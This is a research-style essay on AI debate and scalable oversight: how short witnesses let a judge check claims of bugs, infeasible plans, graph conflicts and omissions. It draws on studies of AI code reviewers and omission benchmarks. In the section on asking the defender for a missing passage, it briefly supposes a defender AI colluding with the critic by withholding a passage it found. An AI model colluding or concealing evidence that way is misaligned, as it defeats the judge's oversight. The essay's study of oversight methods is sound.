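More recent AI reviewers can search an entire project and run its code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The AI reviewers saw each change and the surrounding project and wrote a ranked list of problems, without being told that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 included the known bug in its first five comments for 71.9% of the changes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so for 47.7%.

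Bugs were harder to catch when the evidence lay outside the change. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowing the project, checking other files or running the program. At these odds, a reviewer who caught half of the bugs that needed outside evidence would catch about 72% of the visible ones. On two large private projects, where fewer bugs were visible in the change, success rates were up to 25.5 percentage points lower.

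The reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. To find an interface mismatch, a reviewer has to open the faulty file and also connect it with the code or specification on the other side. Running the program could help, but the reviewers did so in only 8% of their steps. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both described what it was meant to do. The comment and the condition contradicted each other, so together they were a witness to the bug, but the models took the comment as evidence that the condition was correct.

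Paina and colleagues set AI systems the harder task of searching whole projects without a recent change to direct them. The best system found 20.8% of the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Compared with the bugs maintainers fixed, a larger share of those the AI systems reported were local mistakes, and a smaller share involved an agreement between two pieces of code.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of AI findings |
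|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Missing entry in a table that other code consults | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Public type declaration that does not match the code | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Information not passed on to a function that needs it | 2.0% | 0.7% |

### Code written by several agents

Interface mismatches are a particular risk when several AI agents work on a program at once. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of agents separate tasks whose results had to work together. In one simplified example, a function returns a list while the code that calls it expects a dictionary. The two changes merge without warning, but the combined code fails. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both tasks succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 57% for two agents that didn't know about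 each other. On tasks that required incompatible edits to the same code, such as two new options competing for the same position in a function's inputs, the rates were 62% and 16%.

A failure in the combined code is not always a mismatch, because one of the changes may have been faulty already. Xia and colleagues therefore count only the tests that each change passes alone and the combination fails. If *F*<sub>i</sub> is the set of tests that fail with change *i* alone and *F*<sub>blind</sub> is the set that fail when the agents' changes are combined, the number of failures caused by the combination is

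$$\Delta_{\text{blind}}=\left|\,F_{\text{blind}}\setminus\bigcup_i F_i\,\right|.$$

Of 108 runs that paired an agent's code with a deliberate change to a function it used, 105 produced such a failure. A short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. Only one of 834 runs based on pairs of real changes that people had reviewed produced such a failure, perhaps because development and review had already made the changes compatible. The high rate in the constructed tasks therefore shows that agents can easily create mismatches, but not how common they are in practice.

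### Refuting an invented mismatch

AI reviewers still report bugs that don't exist. Paina and colleagues asked a panel of AI judges to check 100 findings from each of nine models and to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. Excluding undecided cases, the panel rejected 5% to 36% of each model's findings. The true rates of false findings may be somewhat higher, because the panel accepted 9 of the 34 findings that a human grader rejected.

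A false claim of a mismatch is easy to refute if the critic has to name both places in the code and the judge can inspect them. The judge can then see whether the critic has misquoted the code or quoted lines that are compatible. If the lines do conflict but other code reconciles them, the defender can point to that code, such as a line that multiplies pound-force seconds by 4.45. The defender only has to disprove this one claim, so the judge doesn't need to read the rest of the program.

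A test run can be equally easy to check. Xia and colleagues at first counted many mismatches that did not exist, partly because they had run some tests on the combined code but not on each change alone. When they ran the same tests in every condition, nearly all the apparent mismatches disappeared. A defender can likewise run the critic's failing test on one change alone. If it still fails, that change has a bug, but the critic has not shown a mismatch.

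A claim that two modules sometimes fail because of timing is harder to refute, since even a thousand successful runs don't rule it out. If the critic has to give the exact order of steps, the judge can replay them and see whether the failure occurs.

Refuting thousands of claims takes a long time, even if each refutation is quick. The system that found the most bugs in Paina and colleagues' test reported 8,285 findings, which would take a judge 138 hours to check at one minute each. A debate could limit the critic to its few strongest claims. This might not lose many real bugs, because when the reviewers tested by Yang and colleagues found the known bug, it was among their first three comments 89% of the time.

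## A plan whose requirements cannot all be met

A plan can fail because its requirements conflict, even when each is reasonable alone. A critic can prove this by showing a set of the requirements that no plan could satisfy together. Any such set is a witness, because adding requirements never makes a set easier to satisfy. The critic may need to show only two requirements, or all of them.

### Finding a time for a meeting

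Suppose a group wants to hold a meeting, and each member is free for one unbroken interval. If no time suits everyone, the member who arrives last and the member who leaves first have intervals that don't overlap. For example, if Ana arrives last, at 3 p.m., and Ben leaves first, at 2 p.m., they cannot meet. If the first departure were instead at 4 p.m., the whole group could meet from 3 to 4, because everyone would have arrived by 3 and no one would leave before 4. A critic can therefore prove that a meeting is impossible by showing two members' calendars, however large the group is.

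Now suppose that 40 people want to meet in a working week of 40 hours, and each is busy for only one hour: the first person in hour 1, the second in hour 2, and so on. Any 39 of them share a free hour, the one in which the missing person is busy, but no hour is free for all 40. The only witness to the conflict is therefore the entire group, and the same is true of *n* people and *n* hours. The certificate complexity has risen from 2 to *n*, although each calendar is almost empty, because one busy hour in the middle of the week splits a person's free time into two intervals.

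The length of the week also limits the size of the witness. If no hour suits everyone, the critic can choose, for each hour, one person who is busy then. It therefore needs at most 40 calendars for a 40-hour week, even if the group has 1,000 members. The judge needs only one look-up per hour to check them.

### Helly's theorem

Two calendars are enough in the first example because an interval is *convex*, meaning it contains everything between any two of its points. A disc or a solid cube is convex too, but a ring is not. Helly's theorem extends the result about intervals to any number of dimensions. *Helly's Theorem* (Amenta, De Loera and Soberón, 2015) states that, for a finite family of convex sets in *d*-dimensional space, if every *d* + 1 or fewer of the sets have a point in common, then all of them do. So if the whole family has no common point, some *d* + 1 or fewer of its members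 have none. Intervals lie on a line, so *d* is 1 and the witness has at most two members.

A plan with *d* adjustable quantities, such as a budget, a number of staff hours and a finishing date, corresponds to a point in *d*-dimensional space. A *linear* requirement limits a weighted sum of these quantities, as in 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 12. It allows all the points on one side of a flat boundary, and this region is convex. Therefore, if a plan's linear requirements cannot all be met, some set of at most *d* + 1 of them cannot all be met either. If a plan has three quantities and 1,000 linear requirements that cannot all be met, the critic needs to show at most four of them.

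Showing that four requirements conflict may take all four of them. *Helly's Theorem* (Grinberg, 2026) gives the equations *x* = 0, *y* = 0, *z* = 0 and *x* + *y* + *z* = 1. They could describe three departments that must each spend nothing but together spend a million dollars. The four equations have no common solution, although any three of them do.

A critic can use the same theorem to show that a budget is too small. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) treats a limit on cost as one more linear constraint. Suppose the original requirements are compatible, but every plan that satisfies them costs at least *t*. Adding the constraint "the cost is below *t*" then makes the requirements incompatible, and some set of at most *d* + 1 constraints is enough to show this. That set must include the cost limit, so at most *d* of the original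 requirements are needed to prove that every plan costs at least *t*.

The limit of *d* + 1 is useful only if the number of variables stays small as the plan grows. A schedule usually has a separate start time for every task, so fifty tasks mean fifty variables. If each task must finish before the next one starts, and the last must finish before the first starts, the smallest witness contains all fifty requirements. The limit is also higher when variables must be whole numbers. A plan that cannot use half a lorry may have no solution even though fractional solutions exist, and the smallest witness can then have up to 2<sup>*d*</sup> members, which for ten variables is 1,024 instead of 11.

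### Farkas' lemma

Helly's theorem guarantees that a small conflicting set exists, but the judge still has to see that its members conflict. Farkas' lemma gives the judge a way to check this when the requirements are linear. Suppose a team has ten weeks to write and then test a program. Writing takes at least six weeks, and testing must take at least as long as writing. Let *x* be the weeks of writing and *y* the weeks of testing. The critic writes each requirement as a ≤ inequality, multiplies it by a nonnegative number, and adds the results.

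| Requirement | Inequality | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks in total | *x* + *y* ≤ 10 | 1 | *x* + *y* ≤ 10 |
| At least six weeks of writing | −*x* ≤ −6 | 2 | −2*x* ≤ −12 |
| Testing takes at least as long as writing | *x* − *y* ≤ 0 | 1 | *x* − *y* ≤ 0 |
| Sum | | | 0 ≤ −2 |

Any plan that satisfied the three requirements would also satisfy their sum. But the variables in the sum cancel and leave a false statement, so no such plan exists.

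In general, we can collect the coefficients of the requirements in a matrix *A* and their limits in a vector *b*, so that the requirements become *Ax* ≤ *b*. Farkas' lemma states that they have no solution exactly when there is a vector of multipliers *v* with

$$v\ge 0,\qquad v^{\mathsf T}A=0,\qquad v^{\mathsf T}b<0.$$

Such multipliers prove a conflict, and the lemma shows that they exist for every conflict among linear requirements, so the critic can always find a proof of this kind.

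Mathematicians already publish such proofs for readers to check. *Cutting Planes for Families Implying Frankl's Conjecture* (2017) prints the multiplier in square brackets beside each row of a conflicting system. *The Laplacian S<sub>n,n</sub> conjecture is true* (2026) uses a version of the lemma for equations, and notes that checking a proof takes only addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A judge with a calculator could check such a proof for a critic's four or five requirements.

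The judge also has to decide whether the inequalities express the requirements correctly. In the example, *x* + *y* ≤ 10 assumes that the team cannot write and test at the same time. If the defender shows that testing can begin after the third week of writing, the multipliers are still correct but no longer prove anything about the plan. The defender might also reply that a requirement is only a preference. If the critic is wrong that the inequalities conflict, the defender can show this by giving values of *x* and *y* that satisfy every inequality the critic has listed.

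Requirements about whole numbers or yes-or-no choices have no equally simple test. If a critic shows ten requirements that involve 30 yes-or-no choices, the judge might have to check about a billion combinations to confirm that none meets all ten. The defender then has the advantage and needs to show only one combination that works, as in the earlier example of a logical formula.

### Minimal unsatisfiable cores

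A *minimal unsatisfiable core* is a set of requirements that cannot all be met, but removing any one of them makes it possible to meet the rest. The team's three requirements form such a core. Without the ten-week limit, the team could spend six weeks on each task. Without the six-week minimum, it could spend five weeks on each. Without the rule about testing, it could write for six weeks and test for four.

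For linear requirements, the multipliers in Farkas' lemma directly give these cores. *Irreducible infeasible subsystems of semidefinite systems* (Kellner, Pfetsch and Theobald, 2018) describes a theorem by Gleeson and Ryan about the set of all valid multipliers. If we scale the multipliers so that *v*<sup>T</sup>*b* = −1, this set is a region with flat sides, and each of its corners corresponds to one minimal core, made up of the requirements with non-zero multipliers. The multipliers must satisfy *d* + 1 equations, one for each variable and one for the scaling, so at most *d* + 1 of them are non-zero at a corner, which is the same limit that Helly's theorem gives.

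A minimal core contains no unnecessary requirements, but it may be far larger than the smallest core. Suppose Carla and Dev join the 40 people who are each busy for one hour. Carla is free only in the first half of the week and Dev only in the second half, so their two calendars are a core. The original 40 calendars are also a minimal core, because removing any one frees an hour. A common method, the *deletion filter*, tests each requirement in turn and discards it if the remaining ones still conflict. It ends with the original 40 calendars if it tests Carla's and Dev's first, and with just those two if it tests them last.

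Finding the smallest core is NP-hard even for linear requirements, as Fischetti (2026) notes in *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*. A quick method for an NP-hard problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. The problem is hard when the number of variables can grow. With three variables, a computer can find the smallest core by testing every group of up to four requirements. Fischetti searched for the smallest cores of 30 models whose requirements conflict, each with at most 1,000 removable elements. For about half of the models, Fischetti proved that no core was smaller than the best one found.

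A critic only needs a core short enough for the judge to read, even if a smaller one exists. Fischetti reports a comparison by Lera-Leri and colleagues on auction and scheduling problems, which suggests that ordinary methods often find a core close to the smallest. The smallest core was more than two constraints shorter than the one from a commercial program in only 7% of cases, and computing it took about 10,000 times as long as running that program. Rounding errors can also make a core invalid. One of the cores in Fischetti's tests passed an official checker but was satisfiable in exact arithmetic, so a critic should give exact multipliers where it can.

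AI planning systems already use cores to explain why a request is impossible. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) describes a travel planner in which a language model translates a request into constraints for a *solver*, a program that searches for a solution or proves that there is none. If the constraints conflict, the solver returns a core. In one case the core showed that a flight did not exist, and the model searched for other destinations and suggested one. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes an assistant that answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" with minimal sets of conflicting goals, and "How can I make the task solvable?" with sets of goals to give up. The two answers can differ considerably, because removing one conflict may leave another. For example, if Carla drops out of the meeting,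 the other 40 people still have no free hour.

### Graphs that need many colours

Some conflicts have no small core. In an exam timetable, for example, two exams *clash* if some student takes both, so they need different time slots. If we draw each exam as a point (a *vertex*) and join clashing exams with a line (an *edge*), we get a *graph*. Assigning slots then amounts to colouring the vertices, with one colour per slot, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A graph is *k-colourable* if *k* colours are enough.

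Some impossible timetables have an obvious witness, such as four exams that all clash with one another when there are only three slots. With two slots, the smallest witness is always a loop of an odd number of exams, each clashing with the next, because the slots would have to alternate around the loop and an odd number makes that impossible. The loop can be as small as three exams or, if the timetable has an odd number of exams, as large as the whole timetable.

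Erdős (1959), in *Graph Theory and Probability*, proved that for any number of colours *r*, there is a constant *c* such that every sufficiently large *n* has a graph with *n* vertices that needs *r* colours but has no loop of fewer than *c* log *n* edges. Any piece with fewer than *c* log *n* vertices then has no loops, so it is a tree or several separate trees, and two colours are enough for it. A critic who shows only a piece of this size cannot prove that the timetable needs even three slots.

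Erdős did not construct such a graph. He showed that a random one almost has the required properties, then repaired it. To avoid loops of *g* or fewer edges, choose slightly more than *n* edges at random, namely *n*<sup>1+*a*</sup> for a small positive *a*. Two things are then true of almost every choice:

- Every set of *n*<sup>1−*b*</sup> vertices, for some smaller positive *b*, contains more than *n* edges.
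- The graph has fewer than *n*/*g* loops of *g* or fewer edges.

Removing every edge that belongs to one of these short loops takes away fewer than *n* edges, so every set of *n*<sup>1−*b*</sup> vertices still contains at least one edge. Vertices of the same colour have no edges between them, so each colour covers fewer than *n*<sup>1−*b*</sup> vertices. The remaining graph therefore needs more than *n*<sup>*b*</sup> colours, which grows without limit as *n* increases.

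The logarithm of *n* grows slowly, so this result alone would allow fairly small witnesses. Erdős (1962) ruled them out with a stronger theorem in *On Circuits and Subgraphs of Chromatic Graphs*. For any *k*, there are arbitrarily large graphs that need *k* colours, even though three colours are enough for any piece containing up to a fixed fraction of the vertices. A timetable could need 100 slots even though any set of up to, say, a millionth of its exams fits into three. The fraction depends on *k* but not on *n*, so the witness grows in proportion to the timetable.

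### Severe conflicts in dense plans

The graphs in Erdős's 1959 construction have few edges compared with the roughly *n*<sup>2</sup>/2 pairs among their *n* vertices. Dense graphs do have small witnesses if we would have to delete many edges to make them *k*-colourable. Alon and Krivelevich, in *Testing k-colorability*, credit this result to Bollobás, Erdős, Simonovits and Szemerédi, who proved it for two colours, and to Rödl and Duke, who proved it for any larger fixed number. The witness size that their proofs guarantee does not depend on the number of vertices, but it is enormous. Much smaller bounds came from *property testing*, the study of algorithms that examine a small part of a large object to decide whether it has some property or is far from having it. A graph with *n* vertices is *ε-far* from *k*-colourable if we would have to delete at least *εn*<sup>2</sup> edges to make it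 *k*-colourable. For a timetable of 1,000 exams and *ε* = 0.01, this means ignoring at least 10,000 clashes.

*Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) gives a method that picks vertices at random, looks at all the edges among them, and rejects the graph if this piece is not *k*-colourable. The method has *one-sided error*, meaning that it never rejects a *k*-colourable graph, because every piece of such a graph is also *k*-colourable. When it rejects a graph, the piece is a witness. The number of vertices the method needs depends on *k* and *ε*, but not on *n*.

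The best general bound is recent. Xu (2026), in *An Improved Bound for Testing k-Colorability*, proved that if a graph is *ε*-far from *k*-colourable, a random sample of

$$q=O\!\left(\frac{k\log k}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

vertices is not *k*-colourable with probability at least 2/3. (The *O* hides a constant factor.) If a critic takes ten independent samples, the chance that all of them miss the conflict is at most one in 59,049. But a constant can still be large. For three colours, Xu's explicit formula gives 2,478 vertices when *ε* = 0.1 and 24,776 when *ε* = 0.01. These are guarantees for the worst case, and a sample may contain a much smaller witness.

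A critic that searches the graph can often prove a flaw with fewer exams than a random sample would need. Alon and Krivelevich distinguish the size of the smallest witness from the size of the sample needed to contain one. For example, suppose the exams form one small group and two equal large ones, and two exams clash whenever they belong to different groups. Three exams, one from each group, are a witness that two slots are not enough. If the small group contains 3% of the exams, the timetable is 0.01-far from fitting into two slots. A random sample needs at least 17 exams to have an even chance of including one from the small group, and without one the sampled exams fit into two slots.

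The smallest witness must sometimes grow as the conflict becomes less severe. For example, *n* exams might be split equally into *m* groups arranged in a loop, where *m* is odd and exams clash when they belong to neighbouring groups. Two slots are enough if the clashes between one pair of neighbouring groups are ignored. There are *n*<sup>2</sup>/*m*<sup>2</sup> of these clashes, so *ε* is 1/*m*<sup>2</sup>. The smallest witness is a loop of *m* exams, which is five exams when *ε* = 0.04 and 101 when *ε* is about 0.0001. For three or more slots, Alon and Krivelevich proved that there are graphs whose smallest witness grows at least in proportion to 1/*ε*.

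*A Characterization of the (natural) Graph Properties Testable with One-Sided Error*, by Alon and Shapira, extends this result from colouring to every *hereditary* property, meaning one that a graph keeps when we remove vertices. If we would have to add or delete at least *εn*<sup>2</sup> edges to give a graph the property, then a random piece whose size depends only on *ε* will probably lack it too. Alon and Shapira point out that small pieces proving the graph lacks the property are relatively abundant, which is why sampling finds them.

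When a property is not hereditary, even a severe violation may have no short proof. Suppose a plan requires that some half of the staff can all work with one another. A critic cannot prove this impossible by pointing to a small group of staff, however far the plan is from meeting the requirement, because the required half might be found among the people the critic has not shown.

For some hereditary properties, the guaranteed sample size is too large to be useful. Carenini, Seth and Yoshida (2026), in *A quantitative container characterization of one-sided testability*, note that the older proofs typically give bounds that are towers of exponentials, and sometimes no computable bound at all. Their theorem replaces these proofs with a direct conversion. If a property has a test that needs few look-ups, it also has a compact structural description, which can be turned back into a test that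 needs a similar number of look-ups.

### Why real plans may not qualify

These results require the conflict to involve a fixed share of all possible pairs. A graph that is 0.01-far from *k*-colourable has at least 0.01*n*<sup>2</sup> edges, so each exam clashes on average with at least 20 others in a timetable of 1,000 exams and at least 200 in a timetable of 10,000. But in many large plans, each task interacts with only a handful of others, however many tasks there are. The condition is even stricter when each requirement involves more than two variables. *A Subsampling Theorem for Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Large Arity* (2026) defines a plan whose requirements involve *k* variables each as *ε*-far from satisfiable if at least *εn*<sup>*k*</sup> requirements must be removed before the rest can all be met. With three variables per requirement, 1,000 variables in total and *ε*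 = 0.01, that means removing at least ten million requirements.

Many faulty plans are also close to being sound. One missing permit can stop a project, although changing a single requirement would fix it. The definition of distance counts every requirement equally, whether it is a legal obligation or a preference for morning meetings. Where the difficulty of a repair does depend on the number of changes, Goldreich and colleagues offer some reassurance, because a faulty design that passes their test is probably easy to correct later. A defender could use the same argument, but only about a dense plan.

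In sparse plans, even a severe conflict may have no small witness. *A Lower Bound for Testing 3-Colorability in Bounded-degree Graphs*, by Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan, studies graphs in which each vertex has at most a fixed number of edges. It measures severity as the share of edges that must be deleted to make the graph 3-colourable. This share cannot exceed one third, because colouring the vertices at random with three colours satisfies two thirds of the edges on average. The paper proves that some graphs come as close to this maximum as one likes even though every piece with fewer than *δn* of the *n* vertices is 3-colourable, where *δ* is a positive constant. The corresponding timetable is almost as bad as possible, but a critic would have to show at least a fixed fraction of it to prove that it contains a conflict.

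The proof again uses random graphs. In a smallest piece that is not 3-colourable, every vertex must have at least three neighbours within the piece. If a vertex had fewer than three, we could 3-colour the rest of the piece and give that vertex a colour its neighbours don't use. A piece of *s* vertices therefore contains at least 1.5*s* edges. In a random graph with few edges, small pieces almost never contain that many.

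*Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries* (Fei, 2025) showed that for every type of constraint problem known to be NP-hard, an algorithm that looks up requirements one variable at a time may have to examine a fixed fraction of a sparse plan. Sparse plans with simpler rules can be easier to test. For timetables with two slots, a number of look-ups roughly proportional to the square root of *n* is enough, and for rules such as "if A and B happen, C must happen", a constant number is enough. Fei's results apply to algorithms that start with no knowledge of the plan. A critic that has already read the whole plan may know a short witness that such an algorithm would be unlikely to find.

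## A work that leaves something out

Some flaws are omissions. A novel can open a subplot and never resolve it, a plan can lack a response to a likely failure, and a codebase can lack code to handle a certain error. The critic's claim is then about every part of the work, because the missing piece could be anywhere. Suppose a subplot opens in passage 40 of a 500-passage novel, and the critic says that nothing afterwards resolves it. Any later passage the judge hasn't seen could contain the resolution, so the smallest witness consists of all the passages from 40 to 500. If the critic is wrong, the defender can refute the charge by quoting a single passage that resolves the subplot.

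| | Two passages contradict each other | A named subplot has no resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the flaw | two passages | the opening of the subplot and everything after it |
| Proof that the flaw is absent | the whole novel | one passage |
| Debater with the short proof | critic | defender |
| If that debater shows nothing | the defender's case is stronger | the critic's case is stronger |

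"Does this novel contradict itself?" behaves like a question in NP, while "Is this subplot unresolved?" behaves like one in coNP. As before, a computer could search the whole text quickly, so the questions differ in how much the judge has to read. ConStory-Bench, by Li, Guo and colleagues, lists abandoned plot elements as a type of error, but its checker records each error as a pair of contradictory quotations, a format that doesn't suit a missing passage.

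### Asking the defender for the passage

A debate can use the defender's short proof in three steps:

1. The critic names the missing thing, quotes the passage that makes it necessary, and states what would count as supplying it.
2. The defender searches the whole work and quotes a passage that fits the description.
3. The judge compares the quotation with the description. If it fits, the charge fails. If the defender has nothing suitable to quote, the judge counts this against the defender.

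Asking the defender to produce the item said to be missing can save the judge reading even when the critic has a fairly short proof. In the earlier example of a textbook that needs a worked example in every chapter, the critic had to show the judge all 20 passages of a chapter that lacked one. If the critic only names the chapter and the defender has to produce the worked example, the judge reads at most one passage.

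The saving has a price, because the defender's failure is evidence of the flaw rather than proof. Let *p* be the probability, before the debate, that the passage is missing, and let *q* be the probability that the defender finds the passage if it exists. Assume that the judge never accepts a passage that doesn't fit. If the defender fails, the probability that the passage is missing becomes

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

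| Chance that the defender finds an existing passage | Result if *p* was 50% | Result if *p* was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

If a weak defender fails to find the passage, that is little evidence that the work leaves it out, especially if the omission seemed unlikely to begin with. The people running the debate can estimate *q* by asking the defender for passages they know exist in similar works. The defender also has an incentive to find the passage if it loses whenever the critic wins, but a defender that colludes with the critic could withhold a passage it has found.

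The search is fairly easy, because the defender knows what to look for. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) contrast this kind of search, which needs at most one check per document, with a search for contradictions, which has to compare pairs. They trained a small model on 22 varied tasks. As the text grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks where the number of checks grows in proportion to the text, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks where it grows faster.

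The defender does need to search everywhere, because long documents repeat facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to delete facts from notes of medical consultations and found that about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. A critic who looks only in the obvious place can easily be wrong about what is missing.

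### Vague and precise charges

Suppose that in chapter 4 of a novel the family mill burns down, and the narrator's brother Daniel leaves town the same night. The critic says, "The brother's story is not resolved." The defender quotes a postcard from chapter 31, in which Daniel writes that he has found work and is happy. The critic replies that the reader never learns why he left. The defender answers that the reader knows what became of him, and that this is a resolution. Both debaters have described the novel correctly, and both can claim victory. The judge decides what "resolved" means only after hearing the evidence, so the more persuasive debater may win regardless of what the novel contains.

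The critic could say instead, "Chapter 4 raises the question of whether Daniel started the fire, and no later passage lets the reader answer it." The postcard would then be irrelevant. A confession would refute the charge, or a scene showing that lightning struck the mill. The defender wins if it can quote such a passage and loses otherwise.

Both sides should agree on the wording of the claim before the defender replies, including whether hints count and how many passages the defender may combine. For example, chapter 12 might establish that only the arsonist could have had the key to the mill, and chapter 27 might mention the key in another man's coat. The defender's proof would then cite two passages, which is still short.

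*Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (2026) describes a way to record a story's setups and payoffs precisely enough for a computer to check them. It treats a setup, such as a boot going missing, as a commitment that stays open until a triggering event leads to its payoff, and it encodes the links between setup, trigger and payoff as executable rules. A critic who says a story leaves something out could use the same format to specify which setup is still open and what would close it.

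Claims that code leaves something out can be vague in the same way. If the critic says that no code handles a failed payment, the defender can point to a general handler that logs every error and carries on. A more precise claim is that nothing stops the program from charging a card twice if the payment service's reply confirming the first charge gets lost. The critic may even be able to prove this with a short witness, a test run that simulates the lost reply and shows the judge the second charge. Novels and most plans can't be tested this way, so the judge has to rely on the defender's search.

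### Do AI models notice omissions?

A critic has to notice an omission before a debate about it can start. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this skill in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave AI models the original and shortened versions, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 cases averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could solve all of them by comparing the two versions. The F1 score is 100 for a perfect list and falls when a model misses a removed line or lists one that wasn't removed. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI evaluations easier to reproduce, reports a later run on 3,278 cases with a newer model and two prompts.

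| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, generic prompt | 98.6 | 100.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, original prompt | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 | 81.1 |

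The models in the 2025 test found added text much more easily than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines into poems instead of removing them, three models scored about 99.5. On removed lines, the same three scored 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because language models attend to relevant pieces of text, and a deletion leaves nothing to attend to. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised the three models' average scores by 16 to 22 points. This fits the explanation, but the marker also showed the models where to look.

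Claude Sonnet 4 had almost no trouble with poems and numbers, and its low scores on code changes were mainly due to false alarms. With the original prompt, it found 99.9% of the missing lines but listed about 13 lines per case when fewer than four were missing. The overall score with that prompt rose from 71.3 in a first attempt to 96.1 after the researchers split the run into smaller batches and repeated the faulty ones.

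A critic reading a novel has no complete original to compare it with. Fox and colleagues' test is closer to this situation, because its AI judges compared a medical note with the transcript of a conversation, and a note isn't expected to reproduce the whole transcript. The test used 500 pairs of notes that differed in one fact and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

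Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. On a held-out set of notes, this method scored 0.79 on omissions, while the best ordinary judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65 in three runs. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from judging each fact separately. A critic who names one missing fact gives the judge this easier task of checking the note for a single fact. Finding the missing fact is still difficult. Among methods that wrongly flagged at most 10% of intact notes, the best caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

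Omissions are harder still to find without a source text. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI reviewers to correct answer keys that contained two wrong answers or lacked two right ones. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong answers but only 15% of the missing ones. A larger version of the model found 38% of the missing answers, but it also proposed more than five unjustified additions per complete key. GPT-5.1 was given an easier task, which listed all 15 candidate words and gave a mechanical rule for choosing among them. It restored 64% of the missing words but also proposed additions to 54% of the complete keys, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

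Chen and colleagues call omissions "witness-poor", but in a short answer key the only difficulty is thinking of the missing answer. Once a reviewer names it, a judge can confirm it is correct and see that the key doesn't contain it. With a novel, the judge can't see that something is missing even after the reviewer has named it.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes a method meant to detect an omission without searching for the missing text. The method changes one fact in a source document and measures how much this changes the probability that a language model assigns to an existing summary. If the probability barely changes, the summary probably leaves that fact out. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 in 80 matched comparisons. Adjusting for the effect of harmless rewording lowered the scores to between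 0.59 and 0.62, so the method would give a critic only weak evidence.

### What the work should have included

Every work leaves out most things, so a critic who shows that something is missing must also show that it belonged there. In the novel about the mill, the defender could agree that no passage reveals who started the fire and argue that the author left the question open on purpose. The defender's failure to produce a passage is evidence only that the answer is missing, and the judge needs a standard of relevance to decide whether that is a flaw.

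Fox and colleagues' results varied greatly with the standard for what a note must include. A simple checker that looked for about 62 facts from each consultation flagged 98.7% of the intact notes, because real notes don't contain them all. A more selective system flagged a note only if it lacked a fact graded as critical. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. When it also flagged missing facts of the next grade down, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the intact ones.

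A written rubric can make judgments of importance more consistent. Without one, two AI models that graded the same medical details agreed barely more often than chance, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. With a rubric, two models scored 0.66, although the two tests used different models and details, which may explain part of the increase. Even with a rubric, people can disagree with the grades. A physician on the research team reviewed ten missing facts that the system had graded as critical. The physician considered all ten important but at first rated only one critical, then six after looking at more context.

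The two sides could agree beforehand on a list of failures that a plan must address, and require it to address them in one place, such as a one-page table of risks. If the table has no entry for floods, that page is a witness of size one, and the defender can't reply that the plan deals with floods somewhere else. A known total can also help, because if a plan must cover twelve sites and its table lists eleven, the judge knows that one is missing before anyone has worked out which. As with the Mars Climate Orbiter's interface specification, however, such a witness proves only that the plan breaks a rule, not that it would fail in a flood.

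## A program that leaks secrets

Many programs handle secrets, such as passwords or medical records, and also show results to people who aren't allowed to know them. If a secret influences the results, the program leaks. A critic can claim either that the program leaks something or that it leaks more than a permitted amount. Computer scientists have proved that the second claim can need far more evidence than the first.

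### Non-interference

An *execution trace* is a record of one run of a program, from its first state to its last. For the programs in this section, it is enough to record the inputs and the output. Each run has a secret input *h*, a public input *ℓ* that an outsider can see or choose, and a public output *M*(*h*, *ℓ*). A program satisfies *non-interference* if the secret never affects the output:

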